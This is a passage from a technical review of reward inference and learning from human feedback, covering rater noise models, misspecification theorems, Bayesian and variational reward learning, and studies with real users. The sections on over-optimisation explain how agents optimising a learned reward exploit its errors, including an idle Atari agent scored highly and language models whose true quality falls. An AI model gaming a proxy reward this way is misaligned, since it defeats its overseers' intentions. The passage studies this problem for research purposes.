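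The proof also assumes that the program finds the most probable hypothesis. I-SABL, which learns the rater's silence rates along with the policy, uses expectation maximisation and can settle on a less probable one. This can happen in the simple version with three possible strategies and an error rate of 0.1, when the record has one "good" for running left at one edge and one silence after a single attempt at each of five other edges. If the search starts from a policy in which left and all five unanswered actions are correct, the rater appears to be punishment-focused, with a probability of 99.5%, so silence counts as approval and confirms the policy. If the search starts from a policy in which the five actions are wrong, the rater appears to be reward-focused, and silence confirms that policy instead. Both answers are stable, but the second makes the record about nine times as probable.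 Running the search from several starting policies and keeping the most probable result would make this failure less likely.

### Where a misspecified posterior settles

Bayesian learners don't stop learning when their rater noise model is wrong. They usually converge on something, and a classical result in statistics identifies what. Let q be the true probabilities of the rater's signals and p_h the probabilities that hypothesis h predicts. As the record grows, the average log-likelihood per signal approaches

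E_q[ln p_h(f)] = constant − KL(q ‖ p_h),

where f is a signal, the constant is the same for every hypothesis, and KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Even a small difference in divergence, multiplied by a growing number of signals, eventually outweighs any prior that doesn't rule a hypothesis out. The posterior therefore settles on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, averaged over the situations in which the learner collects feedback. If one hypothesis describes the rater exactly, its divergence is zero and it wins. If none does, the least bad one wins, and its probability still goes to 1.

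When raters are more accurate in some situations than others, the estimate can depend on where the labels come from as well as on what the rater wants. Suppose a robot has to decide whether its owner wants it in the red room or the blue room, and the owner wants red. The two tasks call for different steps in the hallway, where the owner's labels are right 90% of the time, and at a confusing doorway, where they are right only 30% of the time. The robot assumes 90% everywhere. On average, each hallway label shifts its log-odds towards red by 0.8 × ln 9, and each doorway label shifts them towards blue by 0.4 × ln 9. If more than two-thirds of the labels come from the doorway, the robot becomes certain of blue as labels accumulate.

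On the other hand, linking the states lets good labels in one place outweigh bad ones in another, which is impossible with a separate table for each state. The robot could also check how well its winning hypothesis fits the labels. If 70% of the labels come from the doorway, only 52% of all labels agree with "blue", although the model predicts 90%. The posterior probability can be high even when the fit is poor, because it only compares the hypotheses with one another.

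### Griffith and colleagues' simulations

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The simulated rater used a list of correct actions that a person had written for every state. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers subtracted 10 points for all but one, to preserve the assumption of a single best action. They varied how often the rater responded (L) and how often its labels were correct (C), and ran each condition 500 times, for 300 episodes each time.

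The experiments compared Advise with other ways of adding feedback to the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward Shaping adds a number to the game score for each label. Action Biasing adds it only when the learner chooses an action, and Control Sharing sometimes chooses the action from the feedback alone. The table shows gains over learning from the score alone, as fractions of the highest possible reward, so 0 means no improvement. Each cell lists Pac-Man first and Frogger second.

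| Feedback | Advise | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | 0.77, 0.45 | 0.58, 0.16 | 0.34, 0.07 | 0.54, 0.11 |
| Less consistent (L = 1, C = 0.55) | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.33, 0.05 | −2.87, −0.32 | −0.47, 0.00 |
| Less frequent (L = 0.1, C = 1) | 0.21, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.14, 0.03 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | 0.13, 0.22 | 0.25, 0.09 | −0.18, 0.01 | 0.17, 0.05 |

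The published table swaps the values of L and C between the two middle conditions. It lists L = 0.1 and C = 1 under "reduced consistency", while the text and the learning curves give L = 1 and C = 0.55. The error is almost certainly in the values rather than the condition names, because the text cites the column containing −2.87 as its most extreme example of harm from inconsistent feedback. Labels that are infrequent but always correct would be unlikely to do so much harm.

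With C = 0.55, Advise did about as well as it would have by ignoring the rater. That fits the label counts above, since a rater this unreliable needs hundreds of labels per action. The other methods often did worse than ignoring the rater. However, the comparison favours Advise, which received the true value of C in each condition, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. When the researchers varied the number that Action Biasing assigns to each label, a value of 1,000 helped in Pac-Man with moderate feedback but did great harm with C = 0.55, where the best value was zero. The best setting for a numeric method therefore also depends on how reliable the rater is, but the setting doesn't express that reliability directly.

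Griffith and colleagues also tested how Advise performs when it assumes the wrong value of C, the probability that a label is correct. The true value was 0.8, the rater responded half the time, and the learner assumed 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0. Assuming 0.55 made the feedback nearly useless over 300 episodes. Assuming 1.0 worked better than assuming the true value, probably because immediately following the majority of labels is usually right when 80% are correct. They recommend a slight overestimate, but warn that overestimating can lead to a poor policy when feedback is rare. The test didn't include an assumed value below 0.5, which would have made the learner favor the wrong actions.

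They also enlarged Frogger to 33,360 states, which makes 166,800 counts at five actions per state. For 95% confidence that every count has the correct sign at C = 0.8, the Hoeffding bound gives 84 labels per count, or about 14 million in all. Advise still learned faster than the algorithm that used only the score, so feedback can evidently help long before the whole policy is known with confidence. The other methods, with their old settings, had almost no effect.

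In all of these experiments, the simulated rater made independent errors at the same rate everywhere, as Advise assumes. The results therefore show how fast the method works when its assumptions hold, but they do not test the doubtful parts of the guarantee.

### Loftin and colleagues' simulations

Loftin and colleagues tested the effect of a false assumption about what a rater's silence means. They first used simulated versions of the rat game with up to 20 situations and four actions. The raters followed the SABL model with an error rate of 0.2, which the learners knew. The learners acted at random, so every action got feedback. I-SABL needed fewer episodes than a SABL learner that assumed a balanced rater, and the gap widened as the difference between the rater's two silence rates grew. When the rater was balanced, the two learners did about equally well.

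The next experiment used a grid of 15 by 15 squares. The rater might want the learner to reach any of 48 goals and to avoid one kind of obstacle, another kind, both or neither, which makes 192 possible tasks. The learner's only information about the task was feedback, with an error rate of 0.05. Because the list of tasks was finite, I-SABL could update a probability for every task and strategy directly, without expectation maximisation. The table shows the average number of steps before the intended task became the most probable.

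| Learner | Balanced rater | Reward-focused rater | Punishment-focused rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44.4 | 68.7 | 76.2 |
| SABL assuming a balanced rater | 46.7 | 152.8 | 190.9 |
| SABL assuming a reward-focused rater | 67.3 | 65.0 | Failed in most runs |
| SABL assuming a punishment-focused rater | 65.6 | Failed in most runs | 51.3 |

With a reward-focused rater, I-SABL was about as fast as the SABL learner that knew the rater's strategy in advance (68.7 steps for I-SABL and 65.0 for SABL, each with a margin of error above 20). A learner that assumed a balanced rater took more than twice as long, because it ignored every silence. It still found the task, so the wrong assumption only slowed learning.

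Assuming the opposite strategy is much worse. A reward-focused rater in this experiment stays silent after 86% of wrong steps. A learner that expects a punishment-focused rater treats each silence as approval, so a wrong step raises the log-odds that it was right by 1.41 on average, while a correct step raises them by 2.76. In a single state with one right action, a learner that tried every action equally often would still find the right one, because 2.76 is larger than 1.41. But a learner that acts on its current best guess collects evidence mainly about that guess, and nearly all of that evidence is favourable, so it can follow the first plausible task indefinitely.

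The I-SABL results depend on the rater's true strategy being one of the three that I-SABL considers. The simulated raters also never changed strategy, although some of Loftin and colleagues' human raters did.

### Inferring a reward from the wrong model of a person

A learner that infers a reward function has more to get wrong, since it must also assume how the person turns rewards into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine this for demonstrations with unlimited data. The person's true reward R* produces a policy through some process g. The learner assumes a different process f, so it settles on a reward function R_h for which

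f(R_h) = g(R*).

The model f is called robust to g if R_h is always good enough, which can mean either of two things. The weaker requirement is that R_h has the same optimal policies as R*, and the stronger one is that R_h ranks all policies in the same order as R* does.

A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour isn't robust to any misspecification in either sense. The Boltzmann model is much more robust. It recovers the right optimal policies whenever the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if their mistakes don't follow an exponential formula. Similarly, Advise reaches the same limit for any assumed C above 0.5 if the rater is usually right. Both methods can fail when the person is usually wrong. For example, if someone usually takes the middle path at the fork because they don't know about the shortest one, more demonstrations won't help.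 The learner can recover the full ranking of policies only if the person is exactly Boltzmann-rational and the learner is wrong about nothing except β.

Even the weaker guarantee fails if the learner uses the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Suppose one treat is worth 1 now and another is worth 1.5 one step later. A person with a discount factor of 0.5 values the later treat at 0.75 and prefers the first. A learner given β and the first treat's value, but using a discount factor of 0.9, will infer from the person's choices that the later treat is worth 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83. If 0.9 is the right factor for planning, the later treat is the better choice, at 1.35 against 1, but the learner will keep choosing the first. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising because researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

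#### Do small errors stay small?

These results require exact agreement, so they don't distinguish a slight error from a severe one. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine whether a nearly correct model of the person gives a nearly correct reward. They parameterise the reward function by θ, estimate θ by maximum likelihood, and measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour.

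Hong and colleagues first prove a discouraging theorem. For any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred θ would be more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person whose behaviour departs from the model only at the actions in the dataset. In one example, the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose actions within a tiny interval around the observed one, but only for certain values of θ. The interval is so small that the overall divergence from the model hardly changes. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider such a person unlikely.

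Their second theorem excludes these cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of θ, meaning that it curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

so a better model of the person guarantees a smaller maximum error. For a wrong discount factor, they also bound the divergence by a multiple of the difference between the true factor and the assumed one. The multiple can be very large. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a true factor of 0.9 and an assumed factor of 0.95, the bound on the divergence is 80, which is too loose to be useful.

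In their experiments the errors stayed small. In grid worlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated randomness. In a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated people who misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft or who were still learning to play, and they also imitated the pooled play of ten real people. In each case the reward error shrank as the assumed model approached the person's behaviour. However, each experiment inferred only one number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, which leaves little room for the ambiguity that makes reward inference difficult.

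Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that the second theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which usually doesn't exist, and a concavity condition that Hong and colleagues don't show to be typical. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 produces a large distance without changing any decision. Two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together, even though they rank options in opposite orders.

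One measure of the difference between reward functions first removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as potentials, then scales each reward function to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. This gives 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. By this measure, very mild misspecification can produce very large errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for small errors in the discount factor and the transition probabilities.

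The two groups' findings are compatible. Skalse and Abate mostly describe what can happen when almost any reward function is possible, while Hong and colleagues report results from a setting with only one unknown number. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate also note that restricting the possible rewards can remove the failures. For instance, if only one transition earns a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. This is a good reason to prefer a short list of plausible tasks, like the 192 in the grid world, provided the true task is on it.

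#### Getting the kind of error right

Simulations suggest that the type of model matters more than its exact parameter values. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality makes inference much worse. In many cases, it was much better to assume the right kind of irrationality with the wrong parameter, or the wrong form of short-sightedness for a short-sighted person.

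Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found a similar pattern with simulated people who were still learning the task. The task used a five-by-five grid and 25 possible reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations, a Bayesian learner that assumed a fixed policy gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. The earliest demonstrations misled it most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before collecting data. When the learner accounted for the person's learning but used the wrong setting for how they learned, it usually gave the true reward function a much higher probability. In one case, that probability was at least 20% over most of the range of settings.

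If a person's learning is modelled correctly, it can reveal differences between reward functions that don't show up once their behaviour has settled. Giles and Chan built four reward functions that differ only by potentials, so a person with a fixed Boltzmann policy behaves identically under all of them. A person who learns from the rewards as they arrive changes behaviour differently under each, and with β = 5 the reward learner assigned the true function a probability close to 1.

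Researchers have since tried to prove which of these inferences are possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their results on people who are still learning so that they cover tasks with more than one state. In these tasks, copying the person's last choice in each state loses at most one extra unit of reward per state in total. They conjecture, but have not proved, that an algorithm can match the eventual policy at the rate they expect when a person's choices become Boltzmann-rational.

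Lazzati and Metelli's framework allows a weaker assumption, that the demonstrator's total reward is within some amount t of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward function for which this is true. If t is large enough, the true reward function is always in this set, whatever form the demonstrator's mistakes take. However, the learner doesn't converge to a single answer, because more demonstrations of the same policy don't make the set smaller.

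## Whether the methods scale to high-dimensional tasks

The convergence proof for Advise requires many labels for every action in every state, which no rater can give to a program that plays a video game from the screen. Such tasks are high-dimensional, meaning that each state is described by many numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel. They need more computation and more feedback, and most methods that reduce these requirements keep only part of the posterior.

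### Where the cost comes from

The rat game has twelve positions and about 16.8 million possible policies. With 20 positions, it would have about a trillion. For the twelve-position game, SABL stores only 48 numbers, because when the silence rates are known, the posterior over whole policies is the product of twelve small posteriors, one for each position.

Treating states separately makes the rater's work grow with the number of states. The larger version of Frogger has 33,360 states, so a rater who gave three labels per state and spent two seconds on each label would need about 56 hours.

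In tasks with many steps, a short list of candidate tasks avoids this problem, but the list can grow quickly. In the grid world that Loftin and colleagues used, two kinds of obstacle gave 192 candidate tasks. Each new kind that the rater might want the agent to avoid doubles the list, so 20 kinds would give about 50 million.

If the designer can't write such a list, the learner has to search through reward functions and run a planner for each one it considers. This takes moments in a small grid. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) estimates that drawing a single sample from the posterior for an Atari video game takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century.

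### Neural networks in place of tables

As future work, Loftin and colleagues suggested representing the target policy by a neural network and training it to make the feedback record as probable as possible. A network gives similar answers in states that it represents similarly, so praise in one state affects others. One way to write the objective uses p, the probability that the network gives to the action taken. For a rater who always responds,

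P(good) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

P(bad) = εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p).

The error rate ε reduces the effect of occasional mistaken labels on the network. Suppose p is 0.99 and the rater presses "bad" by accident. With ε = 0.1, this label pushes the network away from the action less than a tenth as hard as it would with ε = 0. However, training produces only a maximum likelihood estimate of the network's weights, not a posterior that would show how uncertain the policy is. The network's design also determines how widely each label is generalized, whether or not the rater would agree with applying it that widely.

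Two methods from the late 2010s learned from live feedback on raw images, but they extended TAMER and COACH and did not infer a target policy. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) used the Atari game Bowling, with the last two screens as a state of 51,200 numbers. Before any person gave feedback, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to summarise each state in 100 numbers, and then froze the part that compresses. Feedback then had to train only about 2,000 weights in a small network that predicts the rater's next signal, and the program reused each signal many times.

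Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, typically giving about 1,000 feedback signals. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up better than their trainers. The original TAMER, which uses a linear predictor, learned nothing useful in the same time. Warnell and colleagues tested only one game because human training data are hard to collect.

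They also found that trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the important action. Treating all delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely worked better than a distribution that favoured short delays. A rater noise model for fast tasks therefore has to cover when people respond as well as how often they are wrong.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep COACH, which used a similar frozen encoder in Minecraft. Two of the authors trained the agent, slowing the game down to give themselves time to react. In 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 feedback signals, they taught it to walk to a gold block or to patrol the edge of a room. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it kept stopping while patrolling, and in some trials it permanently forgot what it had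 learned.

COACH's convergence proof doesn't cover Deep COACH. The proof requires feedback on the current policy, but Deep COACH reuses feedback on earlier ones. It corrects for changes in how often the policy takes an action, but not for changes in how a person would judge that action. An action praised as an improvement on earlier behaviour may no longer be an improvement. The theory also calls for choosing actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, but Deep COACH always takes the most probable action because people find random behaviour hard to judge. It also keeps those probabilities close to equal so that a few signals visibly change what the agent does, which means they can't serve as a measure of confidence.

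### Bayesian inference on learned features

Bayesian REX, a method by Brown and colleagues, keeps the posterior but changes the likelihood. Computing the likelihood of demonstrated actions requires optimal action values, and therefore a planner. Bayesian REX instead uses the likelihood of a ranking of demonstrations, which the Bradley–Terry formula computes from only the total reward of each demonstration. The method has five steps.

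1. Train a network on the demonstrations to describe each screen by 64 features. The network practises by predicting the ranking, the action taken between two screens, the next screen and the time between screens, and by reconstructing images.
2. Freeze the network and add up the features over each demonstration, giving a list of totals Φ.
3. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so that a demonstration's total reward is w · Φ for some weights w.
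4. Draw samples of w from the posterior with a random walk, as PolicyWalk does for rewards. With 12 demonstrations, each proposal takes only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications.
5. Train an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning on the posterior mean reward or the MAP estimate.

Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. In all five Atari games they tried, the resulting agents scored higher on average than the best demonstration. They ranked the demonstrations by true game score, so the test involved no rater error.

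The posterior in Bayesian REX covers only the 64 weights on its features. If those features leave out something the rater cares about, more sampling won't reveal it, and the posterior can be narrow but wrong.

### Replacing sampling with optimisation

Random-walk sampling becomes slow as the number of unknowns grows. Variational inference avoids it by choosing a simple family of distributions, such as normals, and adjusting the means and variances to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximation and the posterior.

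Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to demonstrations with an algorithm called AVRIL. One network outputs a mean and variance for each reward, and another estimates action values. Training penalises inconsistency between the two, so AVRIL needs no planner. It exploits the fact that rewards are easy to calculate from optimal action values:

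R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)].

At the fork, turning into the middle path has an action value of 0.81, and the best action value after that step is 0.9. The reward for the turn is therefore 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. This calculation takes only simple arithmetic, whereas computing action values from rewards requires planning.

AVRIL keeps only one estimate of the action values, and so only one policy, which makes its distribution over rewards too narrow. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a distribution over the action values and derives the rewards from it. The paper compares this method, QVIRL, with AVRIL in 100 random grid worlds small enough for a sampler to provide a reference posterior.

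| Method | States where the 90% interval contained the true reward | Policy score (random = 0, optimal = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

AVRIL was also sensitive to the weight on its consistency penalty. If the weight was too low, the posterior stayed close to the prior, and if it was too high, the posterior shrank to almost a single point.

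QVIRL also works from raw pixels. Given 20 demonstrations by a trained program, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for a leading method that produces a single estimate. These Atari tests show that QVIRL can learn good policies in large tasks, but its reward intervals were checked directly only on the grids.

QVIRL learns from demonstrations rather than from "good" and "bad" labels. But its distribution over action values also gives the probability that each action is the best, which SABL's likelihood requires, so in principle the same approach could learn from labels. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts AVRIL, another variational method, to language models, and points out that AVRIL has to estimate action values for a reward function that is still changing.

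Metz, Geiszl and colleagues used an ensemble of reward models, which is a simpler approach. The designer trains several networks from different starting weights and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. But the networks are not samples from a posterior, and networks with the same design and data can all make the same mistake. In a lunar-landing game and a driving simulation, QVIRL matched the expert with fewer demonstrations than the other methods tested, including an ensemble.

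### Why a single estimate is riskier in many dimensions

The most probable point, called the MAP estimate, can lie in a region that contains almost none of the probability. Suppose a posterior has two peaks of the same shape, one ten times as high as the other but 10% narrower in every direction. With one unknown, the higher peak holds 90% of the probability. With 64 unknowns, the number of weights in Bayesian REX, its volume is only 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.0012, times that of the lower peak, so it holds about 1% of the probability even though the MAP estimate is still at its top.

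The table shows average game scores from Brown and colleagues' Atari experiments, which give some idea of how much this matters in practice. The last column is for T-REX, an earlier method that finds a maximum likelihood reward from the same ranked demonstrations.

| Game | Posterior mean | MAP estimate | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 391 | 393 | 221 |
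| Enduro | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

The posterior mean did better than the MAP estimate in three games, and by a wide margin in Enduro. But the maximum likelihood reward did best in Enduro, so these results don't show that a point estimate is generally worse. Each average covers 30 plays of a game, which doesn't measure how much scores would change if the researchers retrained the agents.

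Optimisation adds a more serious problem, because an agent that searches for behaviour with a high estimated reward tends to find behaviour whose reward is overestimated. Suppose 1,000 behaviours are all worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.2. With a million behaviours it will be about 4.9, and high-dimensional tasks allow far more than a million.

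Brown and colleagues tested an extreme case, an agent that did nothing in Beam Rider. The game ran for almost 100,000 steps. The agent's true score was 0, but its average predicted return over the posterior was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four trained agents. The spread of the posterior revealed the problem, because the 5th percentile of the predicted return was −1,557 for the idle agent and 31.5 for that trained agent.

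In Breakout, a low 5th percentile was a misleading warning sign. A good agent that scored 401 had a 5th percentile of −370, far below the idle agent's 1.0. None of the demonstrations had scored more than 32, so the posterior contained little information about good play. A low 5th percentile can therefore mean that a behaviour is unfamiliar rather than bad. Brown and colleagues corrected the predictions for both agents by adding one ranked example from each, which suggests using uncertainty to decide what to ask the rater next.

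Language models show a similar pattern, known as reward over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters, so they could measure the true reward exactly. They trained other reward models on its labels and then optimised language models against those. The true reward rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve is

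R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model and its data. Here β is unrelated to the reliability of a Boltzmann-rational rater. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true reward peaks at a divergence of about 20 and is back where it started at about 148.

The problem persists when training doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for the true reward. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline.

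### Data coverage and pessimism

More comparisons won't necessarily improve a reward estimate if the compared answers differ in too few ways. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this, assuming that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The maximum likelihood estimate of the weights converges with an error of roughly √(d/n) after n comparisons, but this error is measured only in the directions in which the compared answers differ. The estimate can remain far from the truth in directions that the data barely cover.

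Choosing the action with the highest estimated reward can produce a poor policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which this choice has an average loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n greater than one. A pessimistic learner scores each policy by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Suppose answer A beats answer B in 70 of 100 comparisons. Answer C is worse than both, but it is compared with B once and wins by mistake. The maximum likelihood estimate scores A 0.85 above B and C infinitely far above B, or 3 above if the designer caps differences at 3. The learner picks C, and another 10,000 comparisons between A and B wouldn't change that. A pessimistic learner might subtract 4/√n from the score of an answer with n comparisons. With the cap, A then scores 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45 and C scores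 3 − 4 = −1, so the learner picks A.

A prior protects less reliably than pessimism. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on each difference from B, C's MAP score is 0.40 and A's is about 0.81. But if A had beaten B only 57 times, its MAP score would be about 0.27 and the learner would pick C. The prior pulls uncertain scores towards its mean, whereas pessimism can push them below it.

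Zhu and colleagues' guarantee has a coverage condition. Their bound on the loss multiplies the estimation error by

‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (E[φ(s, π*(s))] − v)‖,

where φ gives the features of an answer and π* is the best policy. Σ summarises how the compared answers differed, v is a reference point that the designer chooses, and λ is a small constant. The expression is small if the comparisons varied in the directions that distinguish the best policy from the reference point. The data can leave out many bad answers, but if nobody has compared anything like the best ones, the guarantee is worthless.

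The bound also loosens quickly as the range of rewards grows. Raising the largest possible reward from 1 to 5 makes the bound about 30 times looser, so the same guarantee requires almost 900 times as many comparisons. When one answer is much better than another, raters nearly always choose it, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

Pessimism can also arise from a Bayesian model. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compute a joint MAP estimate of a demonstrator's reward function and beliefs about how the environment works. Their prior sets how accurate those beliefs are assumed to be. If the prior is strong, the estimated environment must match the recorded data, but training makes it as unfavourable to the learner as possible elsewhere, so the learner plans for the worst where it has no data. With ten expert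 demonstrations and a larger set of recorded movements for three simulated robots, their two algorithms outperformed the others in six of nine tests, though training was sometimes unstable.

Wei and colleagues also bound the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's, provided that the ratio between how often the two visit any situation stays below some constant C. The bound is very loose. Even with C = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an average divergence of 0.0001 between the real and estimated environments gives a bound of 280 times the largest reward, which is more than the largest possible gap of 200 times that reward.

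### Current practice and its guarantees

Large systems mostly use point estimates. Bajgar and colleagues cite Google Maps and self-driving cars on busy roads as successes of inverse reinforcement learning, and note that such work generally learns a single reward function. For language models, *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the form of RLHF behind InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, as the most widely adopted. This form also relies on a single maximum likelihood reward model.

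Zhu and colleagues see RLHF's penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. Their theory gives a reason for using the penalty but doesn't guarantee that it works. Their own algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network, and their proofs assume fixed features, while InstructGPT's developers trained the features too. The penalty is also a crude substitute because it depends on how far the policy has moved, not on how many comparisons support the new answers.

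Lu and colleagues extend the theory to learners that choose which comparisons to request. Their algorithm first explores partly at random, then concentrates on the options that look best. Its average loss over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and it gives confidence intervals for its estimates. But it again assumes a linear score on given features, which for a neural network means learning only the last layer. They used the algorithm to rank existing language models on questions about medical anatomy, not to train one.

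Developers also can't calculate from the number of comparisons in a dataset how far to optimise a policy before its true quality starts to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this number but found no explicit law for its effect, so developers have to find the stopping point by testing.

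## Tests with real users compared with simulated raters

Most of the experiments described so far used a program in place of a person. A program doesn't get bored, can label millions of actions, and makes mistakes at a rate the researchers set. In Loftin and colleagues' simulations, the program generated its feedback from the same model that SABL and I-SABL assume.

A test with simulated raters is partly circular if the feedback comes from the learner's own model of rater noise, because Bayes' rule will then find the target policy given enough labels for every action. The test can still measure how many labels the learner needs and reveal a search that stops at the wrong answer, but it can't show that people give feedback in this way. It also favours the learner whose model generates the feedback. For example, simulated raters who press the wrong button at random favour SABL, while those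 who overlook near misses favour ABLUF.

A simulated rater can match real users' average error rate and still understate how often most of the labels on an action are wrong. Suppose a simulated rater gets each label wrong with probability 8.5%, independently of the others. If it labels an action five times, there is about a 0.5% chance that most of those labels are wrong. Now suppose that one person in ten has misunderstood the buttons and labels at random, while the other nine are each wrong 3.9% of the time. The average error rate is still 8.5%, but if one person gives all five labels, the chance that most are wrong rises to about 5%.

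### Volunteers and paid workers in the rat game

The 8.5% is the error rate that Loftin and colleagues measured among the volunteers who trained the cartoon dog. They recruited these volunteers for two studies from a game design class and a computer science mailing list at North Carolina State University, and from two online communities of dog trainers. Each volunteer could train several dogs, one per session, with a different algorithm controlling each dog. A session counted only if the volunteer pressed a button to say that training was complete. In the first study 71 of 126 people finished at least one session, and in the second 26 of 43 did. (That makes 97 people, although the paper gives a total of 105 elsewhere.)

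The first study compared SABL with two numeric learners, which counted each reward as +1 and each punishment as −1 and chose the action with the highest average. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as 0. SABL learned the right action for all twelve rat positions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the learner that ignored silence and 19% for the other.

The gap is large, but the numeric learners only kept tables of averages and, unlike TAMER, couldn't generalise from one state to similar ones, so the result is stronger evidence against averaging feedback than against TAMER. The task was also tiny, and anyone could see which way the dog should run. The drop-out probably makes all three learners look better than they were, because people who found the game confusing or the dog hopeless were more likely to leave. If bad learners drove more people away, the true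 gap may be larger.

In the second study, I-SABL learned the whole policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. The two took about equally long to get half or three-quarters of the policy right, and I-SABL was faster only after that, as expected, because I-SABL has to learn the rater's habits first.

SABL's success rate fell from 53% to 23% between the studies, although the task and the algorithm were the same. Loftin and colleagues attribute the drop to the volunteers, more of whom had experience training dogs in the second study. People with this experience tended to reward correct actions and ignore incorrect ones. Volunteers began 75% of sessions with this reward-focused strategy in the second study, compared with 44% in the first. SABL assumed a balanced rater, so it learned nothing when volunteers gave no feedback.

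Loftin and colleagues also hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, paying each $0.25 plus a bonus if the learner got at least 90% of the policy right. In the first three experiments, 86% of the workers' sessions were balanced and 11% reward-focused, compared with 41% and 55% of the volunteers' sessions. Whether the learner looked like a dog or a robot made no significant difference. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% when it stayed silent, but this difference wasn't significant either.

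I-SABL's advantage over SABL would probably be much smaller with these workers, because they left fewer silences to interpret. In the simulated grid world, the two algorithms were almost equally fast with a balanced rater. Much of I-SABL's success with real people may therefore be due to which people answered the recruitment email. The paid workers also trained both algorithms, which were assigned at random, but the paper compares the algorithms' performance only for volunteers.

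#### How often people were wrong

Paid workers who trained dogs or robots had an estimated error rate of 3.4%, less than half that of the volunteers. The workers' consistency C was about 0.97, and the volunteers' was about 0.92. Both groups were more accurate than the simulated raters in small games, for which Loftin and colleagues had assumed a C of 0.8.

Both estimates use explicit labels only, because nobody can tell whether a silence was a mistake. They also count a label as wrong if it came so late that it was applied to the next action, which one volunteer reported happening. The estimate for paid workers may be too low. When Loftin and colleagues counted these workers' strategies, they left out sessions in which the learner got less than half of the policy right. If they did the same here, they excluded the people most likely to make mistakes.

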